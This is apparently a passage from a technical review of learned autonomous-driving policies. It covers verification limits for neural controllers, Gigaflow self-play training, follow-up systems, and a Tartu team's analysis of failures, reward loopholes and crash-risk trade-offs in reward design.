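The 2019 parking-lot policy crashed from some of the starts in its simulator, so no method could prove it safe for all of them. A verifier could at most identify the starts from which it is safe.

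Network size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a neural controller. In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues avoided convolutional layers because their tool would have had to treat each one as a very large dense layer. If the parking-lot grid had 40 by 40 cells, the first convolution alone would output 48,000 values. Current verifiers accept convolutional layers and can run computations in parallel on a graphics card.

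The grid input is harder because a cell's value jumps when the edge of an obstacle crosses into it. Suppose the car's position is uncertain by a few centimetres, so 20 cells could each have either of two values. Together they could form more than a million grids (2²⁰), most of which the car could never encounter. If the verifier lets every cell vary independently, it makes the same mistake as the calculation that separated speed from braking. To avoid this, it needs an exact model of how the grid depends on the car's position and heading, and must then split the set of states wherever a cell changes.

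A task lasts up to 25 seconds, or 250 steps in the simulator and 1,250 on the real car, compared with 70 steps for the racing car. Ivanov and colleagues suggest breaking a long drive into sections. If the car always leaves one turn in a state from which the next turn is proven safe, the proofs for the individual turns together cover the whole drive. This suits a parking lot with similar lanes, but each parked vehicle whose location isn't fixed adds two variables for its position and one for its heading.

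RoVer-CoRe's approach might work for a single map with a fixed target. The bicycle model has five state variables, so the calculation needs 10,000 times as many grid points as the rover's. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds in the comparison with NNV 2.0. If the time grew in proportion to the number of grid points, one map would take about three days. Engineers would have to repeat the calculation whenever a parked car moved.

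Verification would be easier if the controller were designed for it from the start, for example by giving it the distances to the nearest obstacles instead of a grid. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses reachable sets during training, so that the network learns to keep them small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis, which reduces the computing time.

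### Conditions on a proof

A proof applies only to the model, and the racing car showed how much a model can leave out. For the parking-lot car, the model would have to include the delay of the motor and steering, the errors of the Kalman filter, and obstacles that the laser scanners miss. Each addition enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof harder. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares proofs, simulation and road tests. It rates proofs highest for covering all the situations within the model, but lowest for realism, because detailed models take too long to analyse.

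The verification software also has to be correct. Wang and colleagues found that simulated flights of a quadrotor left the set that CORA, an established tool, had computed for it. That set was therefore not an over-approximation, and a proof based on it would have been invalid. Comparing the computed sets with simulated runs is an easy way to catch such errors, though it can't rule them out.

Retraining changes a network's weights and invalidates the proof. The tool then has to repeat the whole calculation, and the new network may be harder to verify than the old one. Ivanov's team trained three networks with each of four combinations of algorithm and size, and in two of the four combinations, Verisig completed the proof for only some of the three networks. Zhao and colleagues expect proofs to save effort after an update because often only a small part needs to change, which may be true of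 a hand-written controller but not of a neural network.

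## 2025 to 2026: policies trained against copies of themselves

On a public road, other drivers react to what a car does. The learned controllers described so far were trained with little of this interaction. The parking-lot policy treated every other vehicle as parked, and the car in Parma trained on streets without traffic. A designer who adds traffic to a simulator must decide how it behaves. Cars replayed from recordings can't react, so they will drive into the learned car if it is in their way. Cars that follow a formula react, but always in the same way, and a model trained on human driving covers only the behavior in its recordings.

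Self-play removes the need for a separate model of other drivers. The policy in training controls all the cars in the simulation, each with its own position and destination, so the other cars drive better as the policy improves. The method had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a team at Apple applied it to driving on a far larger scale than earlier attempts, using its own simulator and training system, Gigaflow.

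### What each simulated driver observes

Gigaflow leaves perception out. The network receives numbers that describe the scene, as if the car's sensors had already done their work.

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| The car itself | offset from the lane centre, heading relative to the lane, speed, speed limit, steering angle, acceleration, length and width |
| Lanes | the 80 nearest lane points, 40 m apart and up to 200 m away, each with the driving distance to the next goal |
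| Road edges | the 80 nearest edge points, about 1 m apart |
| Signals | nearby stop lines and traffic lights |
| Other road users | position, heading, velocity and size of the 20 nearest within 200 m |
| Driving style | the weights in the driver's own reward |

At a junction, the policy can use the distances attached to the lane points to compare how far each branch is from its goal. The network has no memory, but it receives the velocities of other road users, so it can anticipate their movement in a way the parking-lot network could not. It does not receive their accelerations, destinations or driving styles.

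The number of nearby cars varies, but a dense layer needs a fixed-length input. So Gigaflow runs the same small network on the data for each nearby car and keeps only the largest value of each output. If three cars produce the pairs (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), the result is (0.7, 0.9), regardless of their order. Lane points and road edges go through the same kind of step. Three layers of 1,024 units then turn the combined features into a command. The policy and a separate value network have about three million parameters each.

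### Twelve commands

Every 0.3 seconds during training, the policy chooses one of twelve commands. Each combines a forward jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ with a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. In the 2016 TORCS tests, a fixed list of steering settings made the car steer abruptly. Gigaflow's list is less of a problem because its commands set jerk, so each one changes the sideways acceleration by at most about 1.2 m/s² before the random scaling described below.

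Suppose a car drives straight at a constant 10 m/s and the policy chooses a jerk of +4 m/s³ both forward and sideways. After 0.3 seconds, each acceleration is 1.2 m/s² and the speed is 10.18 m/s. At that speed, a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s² requires a curve with a radius of 86 m, which corresponds to a front-wheel angle of 0.032 rad for a wheelbase of 2.8 m. The kinematic bicycle model then moves the car 3.03 m along this curve, which turns it by 2 degrees.

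At 2 m/s, the same sideways command would require a wheel angle of 0.70 rad, but the simulated wheels turn at no more than 0.6 rad/s, half the limit in the parking-lot simulator. They reach 0.18 rad in one step, so the car gets a sideways acceleration of only 0.26 m/s². The simulator also caps sideways acceleration at 4 m/s², which keeps the car within the range where the bicycle model is reasonably accurate on a dry road.

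To vary the vehicles, the simulator scales each car's response to throttle and steering commands by random factors between 0.8 and 1.25. The network receives both factors as inputs, so anyone who puts the policy on a real car has to measure them first.

### Driving styles as inputs

The reward has nine terms, and this table lists those with the largest weights. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each driver at the start of an episode.

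| Event | Reward | Range of the weight α in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk, per step and limit exceeded | −α | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms cover lane position and direction, forward progress, reversing and the passing of time. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 when it hits something at 10 m/s, which is as much as it earns at one waypoint, while a driver with a weight of 3 loses 4.

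Because the policy receives its own reward weights as input, one network learns a range of driving styles, and an engineer can later select a cautious one without retraining. The weights also make the traffic harder to predict. Each driver can't observe its neighbours' weights, and some neighbours run red lights while a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also sometimes hides all other vehicles from up to 5% of the drivers and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. It leaves these drivers' actions out of the training data, so the policy learns to handle such behaviour without learning to imitate it.

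Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, because if a light lasted long enough, the policy could earn more reward by running it than by waiting. The discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a goal loses 3% of its value during a ten-second wait but 18% during a one-minute wait. They report that the policy still waited at the longer lights it met in tests.

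### Discarding most of the data

Most driving is uneventful, and a car following an empty lane teaches the policy almost nothing. The value network predicts such moments well, so the estimated advantages are close to zero and barely change the policy. Liu and Feng had pointed out how much training would gain from ignoring uninformative data, and how hard it is to identify. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use the advantage itself to identify it, in a procedure they call advantage filtering:

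1. Compute the advantage Â of every recorded step with generalized advantage estimation.
2. Find the largest |Â| in the current batch and update a running average of these maxima, giving the new value a weight of 25%.
3. Discard every step whose |Â| is below 1% of that average.
4. Train with PPO on the rest.

If the running average is 5, the threshold is 0.05. A step with an advantage of 0.01 drops out, while one with an advantage of −0.8, perhaps just before a near miss, stays.

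On average, the filter discarded about 80% of the data. This raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second, since there were far fewer gradients to calculate. In a comparison with a reduced computing budget, the filter also improved the driving. The unfiltered version levelled off at a clearly lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks, and its drivers failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. The simulator still has to produce every uneventful kilometre before the filter discards it, so the method suits cases where simulation takes little compute.

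Eight graphics cards ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, the system completed a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or about 9,500 years of driving. The parking-lot policy, by comparison, had trained on 5.7 million steps. At the quoted price of about $5 per million km, the run would have cost around $8,000.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the far lane still merged unreliably after 10 billion steps, but after 100 billion, every car got through in all test runs.

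### Results on outside benchmarks

The team tested the policy on three established benchmarks without further training. CARLA provides routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded real traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. In both, most of the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

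| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, standard test routes, score out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax, scenarios in which the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The earlier methods were each trained or hand-designed for one benchmark, while the same Gigaflow policy was tested on all of them. The margins vary considerably. On nuPlan the margin is 1.6 points, and on the LAV routes the earlier method's score varied by 9 points between runs. CARLA is also closer to the policy's training environment than the other two benchmarks are, because Gigaflow's eight training maps are stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's own.

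Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each of the 15 collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving. In the other two, another vehicle had run a red light.

On Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The team attributed 104 of these collisions to the behavior of the benchmark's own cars, such as swerving straight into the policy's car, and 78 to scenarios that began mid-collision. They judged that the remaining five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

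The developers made these judgments about their own system, though they published videos of every case. Waymax registers a collision in 0.61% of scenarios even when it replays what the human driver did, which supports the general picture. The benchmark evidently produces some collisions that have little to do with the driving.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

The best-known number from the paper is that a Gigaflow car drives more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, between incidents. For comparison, the paper cites 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States and 24,800 km per crash from a study in San Francisco. In one respect the comparison is strict on Gigaflow, since an incident is any collision or any departure from the road, however minor. But running a red light doesn't count, and the conditions were very favourable:

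- Every car in the simulation was a copy of the same policy.
- All of them had the highest collision weight used in training.
- The cars responded to commands without the random disturbances of training.
- Each driver perceived the other vehicles as 10 cm larger on every side than they were.
- The policy chose a command 15 times a second, compared with about three times in training.
- Traffic lights ran on CARLA's regular schedule.

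The average speed works out at about 20 km/h.

Copies of one policy share the same driving habits. If the policy tends to wait for a car on its left, the copy driving that car tends to go, and neither has to guess. Human drivers were not part of this training and may not share these habits. The Waymax results give an idea of how much this matters. According to the paper, each scenario covers less than 100 m, so all 44,097 amount to at most 4,400 km. The policy was at fault in five collisions over that distance, or one every 880 km at most. With so few collisions the estimate is uncertain, but even the favourable end of its 95% interval, about 2,700 km per collision, is less than a thousandth of the 3 million km.

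The two figures measure different things. The Waymax scenarios contain many merges and unprotected turns, and perception errors or erratic cars contributed to the five collisions. The Waymax results still show that the long-distance figure can't predict a crash rate among other kinds of drivers. That figure is good evidence only that many of these policies together can keep traffic moving in a simulated town for a very long time, which is useful to anyone who needs traffic for a simulator.

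The figure also bears on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument about rare accidents. One incident in 17.5 years is about one in 920,000 ten-minute episodes, and the penalty for a collision was only 3 to 5. By their reasoning, a penalty this small can't stop a policy from accepting such a risk if doing so gains it any reward. The risk apparently gained it very little among cautious copies of itself, but small risks may again increase its reward among impatient human drivers.

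### Real maps and open code

Gigaflow's code was not public, so other groups had to rebuild it. One attempt, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), fell short of the original's benchmark results.

*TerraZero* (2026), by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition, addresses three weaknesses they see in Gigaflow. Gigaflow trains only on variants of a few synthetic maps, its streets lack construction zones, crash scenes and jaywalkers, and it uses the same bicycle model for every road user, from pedestrian to lorry. TerraZero adds real street maps from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets and fills them with parked cars, roadworks and rule-based pedestrians who cross the road, alongside the copies of the policy. Pedestrians, cars and lorries each get their own equations of motion, with tyre forces for the lorries. Wu and colleagues report the best results so far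 for a fully learned policy on both nuPlan and InterPlan, a collection of rare and difficult scenes. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and goals in addition to separate dynamics.

TerraZero simulates 2.8 million steps per second on eight graphics cards. Its comparison table lists Gigaflow at 530,000, which matches Gigaflow's speed without advantage filtering. With filtering, Gigaflow reaches 1.2 million, so TerraZero is about 2.3 times as fast rather than about five times.

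Later in 2026, researchers from the supplier Valeo, the institute KE:SAI and New York University released an open version of Gigaflow. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it matches the benchmark performance of both Gigaflow and TerraZero and can run the original training recipe on one graphics card instead of eight. With eight recent cards, it simulates 10.5 million steps per second. Newer hardware accounts for part of this gain. Other researchers can now inspect and retrain such a policy themselves, which probably matters more to them than the gain in efficiency.

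### Starting from camera images

All of these policies receive exact positions, which no real car has. *Pictura* (2026) describes a simulator that addresses this by giving every simulated driver a camera view. But a network that can interpret images is large, and training it by trial and error over billions of steps takes too much compute.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, split training into three stages. First, they train a small teacher network by self-play, much as in Gigaflow, with exact positions as input. Next, a larger student network drives all the cars in a simulator that draws the world from each driver's viewpoint as plain boxes and strips. At each moment, the software copies the scene, lets the teacher drive on from there, and trains the student to output the path the teacher took. The student therefore gets immediate corrections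 in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary imitation of human recordings doesn't provide. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that interprets images, using real photographs paired with simulated views of the same scene.

They tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real camera footage, and compared it with a network of the same design that had learned from human driving.

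| Difficulty | Self-play student | Trained on human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| Medium | 51.9 | 34.6 |
| Hard | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| Extreme | 21.6 | 32.5 |
| Average | 38.5 | 35.7 |

The higher average comes almost entirely from the medium scenes. The student did clearly worse in the extreme ones. But Rowe and colleagues got these results without using any human trajectory as a training target, and they found that more self-play training kept improving the student.

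### Self-play or mixed traffic

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi reached a higher HUGSIM score, 46.6, with a teacher that by default trains without self-play. The teacher controls a single car. Most of the vehicles around it follow IDM, a few may brake suddenly, and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. The teacher has 5.7 million parameters, nearly twice as many as Gigaflow's policy, and also trains with PPO, in up to 196,608 worlds at once.

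The Xiaomi team also tried letting the policy drive some of the surrounding cars, but this brought only a small benefit on nuPlan. The team attributes this to nuPlan's own traffic, which follows IDM and so can't test how well a policy deals with more natural drivers. This is plausible, and mixed training has the further advantage of exposing the policy to the same formula that the test uses. However, the explanation weakens the evidence for Gigaflow, whose nuPlan score comes from the same kind of traffic. A high nuPlan score shows that a policy drives well among simple, predictable cars, however it was trained.

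For real-world deployment, the team chose the version with self-play because they judged that cars controlled by the policy respond more naturally than cars that follow IDM or replay a recording. The nuPlan results neither support nor contradict this judgement.

### How much human driving a policy needs

Researchers disagree about whether self-play can work without any human data. The objection is that human drivers follow conventions that self-play may not reproduce. Cars avoid colliding whether they all keep left or all keep right, so copies of a policy can settle on either. Gigaflow's reward resolves this particular case by penalising travel against the lane direction. Nobody has written a reward term for the many smaller conventions, such as who goes first when a parked lorry leaves room for one car.

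Gigaflow's results support both sides. On a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, ahead of several models trained on human driving but behind the best of them, which scored 0.66. A policy that never moves scores 0.50, so the useful range of scores is rather narrow. On Waymax, Gigaflow's car was on average 5.9 m from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 2.3 m for an imitation policy. Other drivers may not expect the car to be there, even if its position is no worse than the human's.

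*SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play and adds a reference model, a large network trained on recorded human driving. The policy earns extra reward for behaviour to which the reference model assigns high probability. This requires a large dataset, and running the reference model alongside the simulator slows training.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human data is enough. They first train a small imitation policy τ on, for example, 30 minutes of recordings from the Waymo dataset. They then train the real policy π by self-play with a very simple reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The quantity to minimise is

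L = L_PPO + λ · average of D_KL(τ ‖ π),

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss and λ sets the strength of the human influence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far π's probabilities for the next command are from τ's. Suppose that in some situation the imitation policy brakes with probability 0.7, holds its speed with 0.2 and accelerates with 0.1. If π has the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is 1.17. If π has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is only 0.03. The penalty is largest where π almost rules out something a human would often do.

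Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. In the test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenarios while all other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Human data | Any collision | Collision at fault | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
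| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds compared with training without any. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of flawless drives hardly changed. With ten minutes of data, that share fell. An imitation model trained on the whole dataset, 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of the scenarios.

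Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for needing nine hand-tuned reward terms, and present human data as the easier way to get the same result. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the policy without human data had only the simple reward, with no terms for lanes, comfort or traffic lights and no random driving styles. The table shows that a little human data helps a policy with that simple reward. It doesn't show whether the same half hour of human data would improve Gigaflow, or whether Gigaflow's reward would have prevented the same collisions.

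Wu and colleagues object to imitation in principle, because it ties the policy to what the recordings contain. That objection applies less to a method that uses 30 minutes of data than to one that uses a reference model trained on hundreds of thousands of scenarios. The systems described as free of human demonstrations also learn something from people. Gigaflow's designers wrote human traffic rules into the reward, and DriveZero trains its teacher to head for points that the recorded driver later reached.

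The dispute is about how a policy interacts with people, but neither Gigaflow's tests nor those of Cornelisse and colleagues included any. The cars standing in for human drivers either replayed recorded driving, and so never gave way, or followed a formula that reacted without hesitation. A policy that pushes into a gap may look dangerous among the replayed cars and harmless among the formula-driven ones, while a real driver might brake, honk or speed up.

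## 2026: how self-play policies fail

Gigaflow failed so rarely in its tests that there is little to learn from its failures about self-play as a method. A more informative source is *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, in which Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu tried to rebuild Gigaflow. They trained two policies in much the same way, but both performed far worse, and the team reviewed nearly 300 failures to find the causes. They eventually want to run such a policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia.

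### Training on a real city's map

The team used PufferDrive, a fast open-source driving simulator, and loaded a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode takes place in a random 200 by 200 metre square. Copies of the policy control 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, among parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. Each of these 32 vehicles has up to eight waypoints to reach, about five seconds apart.

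Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s² and one of 13 steering angles of up to 38 degrees to either side. The simulator's standard list contained only sharp angles, and the cars had trouble staying in line with the road, so the team replaced some of the sharpest with smaller ones.

The table lists the main rewards, where v is the speed in m/s.

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight C |
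|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s², per step | −C | 0 to 0.01 |

Smaller terms reward a driver for keeping to the centre of the lane, pointing along it and moving. As in Gigaflow, each driver gets random reward weights, and the policy receives them as inputs. For the tests, the team set all the weights to their highest values.

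The two networks have about 600,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow's network. One, Deep Sets, condenses the data on nearby objects as Gigaflow does and adds a memory of earlier steps. The other, a Transformer, relates every object to every other one but receives data from only the current step. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics card. Deep Sets gathered 630 years of driving experience, while the slower Transformer gathered 57.

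### Hidden steering and acceleration gains

PufferDrive applies steering and acceleration commands directly. CARLA passes them through a more complex model of the car, so the same command can turn the car more or less than it did in training. To prepare the policies for this, the Tartu team multiplied each simulated vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by separate gains, drawn at random between 0.9 and 1.1 for each vehicle.

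Suppose a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase drives at 5 m/s and the policy commands a steering angle of 10 degrees. With a gain of 1.1, the wheels turn to 11 degrees. The bicycle model then gives a turn rate of 19.9 degrees per second instead of 18.0, so after three seconds the car's heading is off by more than 5 degrees. The policy doesn't receive the gain as an input, so it can do well only by using the car's observed motion to correct the difference.

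Gigaflow's policy received its gains as inputs. Hiding the gains from the policy removes the need to measure them on each new car. When trained without random gains, the Tartu policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Training with random gains doesn't cover the late responses that disrupt policies on real cars, because a constant gain can't reproduce a delay.

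The team also hid the road's friction, which varied between 0.7 and 1.3. Early policies had taken sharp bends at impossible speeds, but with limited friction, a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide.

### Low scores and what the benchmark counts

The table shows the scores on three sets of CARLA routes, with the share of each route completed in brackets.

| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
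|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test routes | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

On the LAV routes, the Transformer drove much further than Deep Sets but scored lower, because driving further gave it more opportunities to commit infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor below 1 for every infraction, such as 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs three red lights and two stop signs scores 100 × 0.7³ × 0.8² = 22.

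Research teams have exploited this formula themselves. A car that completes 80% of a route without an infraction and ends its run there scores 80 points, while one that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70. The CARLA team reports that entrants ended their runs early for this reason, and in March 2025 it introduced a linear penalty to stop the practice.

Many of the infractions also arise because the two simulators define red-light violations differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car whose outline touches a stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line before the light turned red but wasn't yet fully inside the junction when it did. The team inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and attributed about 84% of them to this difference.

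These cases don't account for the whole gap. If they make up the same share of violations on all routes, removing them would cut the Transformer's rate on the standard test routes from 2.20 violations per kilometre to about 0.35. Gigaflow's rate was 0.01, under CARLA's stricter definition.

The stop-sign violations are similar. Tartu's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common there, so the team treated them all as yield signs. CARLA requires a full stop at stop signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the team reviewed, the policy had nobody to give way to, so it drove as its designers intended. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous because the policy should have given way and didn't stop.

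### Loopholes and omissions in the reward

The other 16% of the red-light violations, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. In the simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and run the red light without a penalty.

The reward penalises driving against the direction of a lane by at most 0.025 per step. The penalty for a one-second detour is therefore about 0.25, compared with 1 for crossing the line at the highest weight.

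In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for finding such errors and applied them to the rewards in 19 publications. They object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the policy for correctly optimising a flawed reward, and use "learnable loopholes" instead. To confirm a loophole, they suggest taking a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward is flawed. They found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers usually adjust a reward until the policy looks acceptable, as all eight research groups that described their design process had done. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may fit only the situations in which its designers watched the policy, as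 the Tartu stop lines illustrate.

Another of their checks is for missing attributes, which are outcomes that the reward doesn't account for. The Tartu reward has no term for giving way at stop lines or to pedestrians, so the policy's behaviour at crosswalks was mixed.

The team built 64 scenarios in which a pedestrian stands at the roadside waiting to cross. The Transformer stopped for the pedestrian in 39% of them. In a second version, where the pedestrian walks across on a fixed path, the Transformer stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%.

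The team counts the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%. This definition is generous, because the car never stopped in most of these cases. Passing close behind a pedestrian is safest when their path is predictable, and the pedestrians in training never changed course. A real pedestrian who hesitates or turns back could end up in front of the car.

### The crash risk that a reward makes worthwhile

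The Tartu reward penalizes collisions, but often only lightly. At 5 m/s, a driver with the highest collision weight loses 1.5, the reward for six waypoints. A driver with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.15, less than the 0.25 for a single waypoint. The penalty equals the reward for one waypoint at a weight of 1/6, so at this speed about one driver in six gains more from the next waypoint than it loses by hitting something on the way. Drivers with a weight below 0.5 also keep driving after a collision and can collect more waypoints.

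The team included these careless drivers to make the traffic more varied, and the policy responded to the weights. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a weight below 0.1, whereas only 19% of random pairs would include one.

Knox and colleagues use such trade-offs to calculate how much crash risk a reward makes worthwhile. They compare three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked if the probability of success p satisfies

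G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

The same calculation applies to the Tartu reward at its highest collision weight, leaving out the small terms. A successful drive past eight waypoints earns 2.0. A drive that crashes at 5 m/s after four waypoints earns 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a parked car earns nothing. The equation gives p = 0.2, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if more than one drive in five succeeds. At 5 m/s the eight waypoints cover about 200 metres, so the break-even success rate corresponds to about one collision every 150 metres. With a collision weight below two thirds, even the drive that crashes earns more than staying parked.

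Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate in detail, seven scored crashing above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable.

These figures don't predict how often a policy will crash, because a policy that can reach its waypoints without a collision gets more reward by doing so. The Tartu Transformer collided with other vehicles in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow. The low penalty matters when driving cautiously means reaching fewer waypoints. Suppose a car at a junction can gain one extra waypoint by pulling out early. At the highest weight, pulling out raises its expected reward if the chance of a crash is below about 14% (0.25 / 1.75). The threshold is somewhat lower if a crash would also make the car miss later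 waypoints.

Designers keep the crash penalty low because, if it is too high early in training, the policy may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or that the penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the policy improves.

### Roads unlike those in training

Some of the failures are unrelated to the reward. The Tartu policies left the prescribed route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint and the car turned another way. They got stuck in 17%, sometimes because the car stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to continue. The Tartu team suspects that such turns were too rare on the Tartu map. Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so its lead partly reflects familiarity with the roads.

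In Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios and Deep Sets in 4.32%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The team reviewed 56 failures in Waymax, including some where the vehicle left the road.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appeared in front of or inside the policy's car | 20% |
| Drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| Turned away from the edge too sharply, so the rear of the car hit it | 14% |
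| A vehicle in front or from the side braked and the policy hit it | 14% |
| Left too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| Moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The benchmark caused the first group of failures. In nearly half of all failures, the car leaves too little clearance from an edge or another vehicle. More training or finer steering angles might reduce these errors.

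### Relying on other drivers to make room

In one test, the Tartu policies crossed junctions without a collision but ignored the right of way. The team set up 63 scenarios in which one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The policy drove both cars, which would collide if neither slowed down. In 59% of the scenarios, the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenarios, the yielding changed in only one.

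The cars evidently decide who goes first some other way, probably from their positions and speeds. That works between copies of one policy, but a human on the main road would expect to have priority and might not brake. Something similar happened in CARLA when the policy's car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both stopped in time, but neither made room for the other, so the policy's car stayed stuck.

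In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues measured how much a self-play policy depends on the traffic it trained with. They trained a policy for 100 billion steps with a simple reward for reaching a goal without colliding or leaving the road. They then had it drive one car and varied what controlled the others. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,000 especially interactive scenarios from the Waymo dataset and 1,000 random ones.

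| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions, interactive | Reached the goal, interactive | At-fault collisions, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| IDM, the car-following formula | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.4% |
| SMART, a model trained on human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.7% |
| A self-play policy set to drive cautiously | 5.1% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% | 9.5% |

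The collision rate was eight times as high with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as with familiar traffic, and about forty times as high with replayed human drivers. Cautious drivers also caused problems, so the policy depends on other drivers behaving as they did in training, not just on their being polite.

The figure for replayed humans overstates the danger on a real road because the recorded drivers can't react. Many of these collisions were still avoidable. A car that followed the IDM formula was at fault in 3.6% of the same interactive scenarios, although it reached its goal in only 12.4%. The size of the effect also depends on how the policy was trained and how a benchmark assigns fault. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data was at fault in 2.1% of random Waymo scenarios with replayed traffic, compared with 9.5% here.

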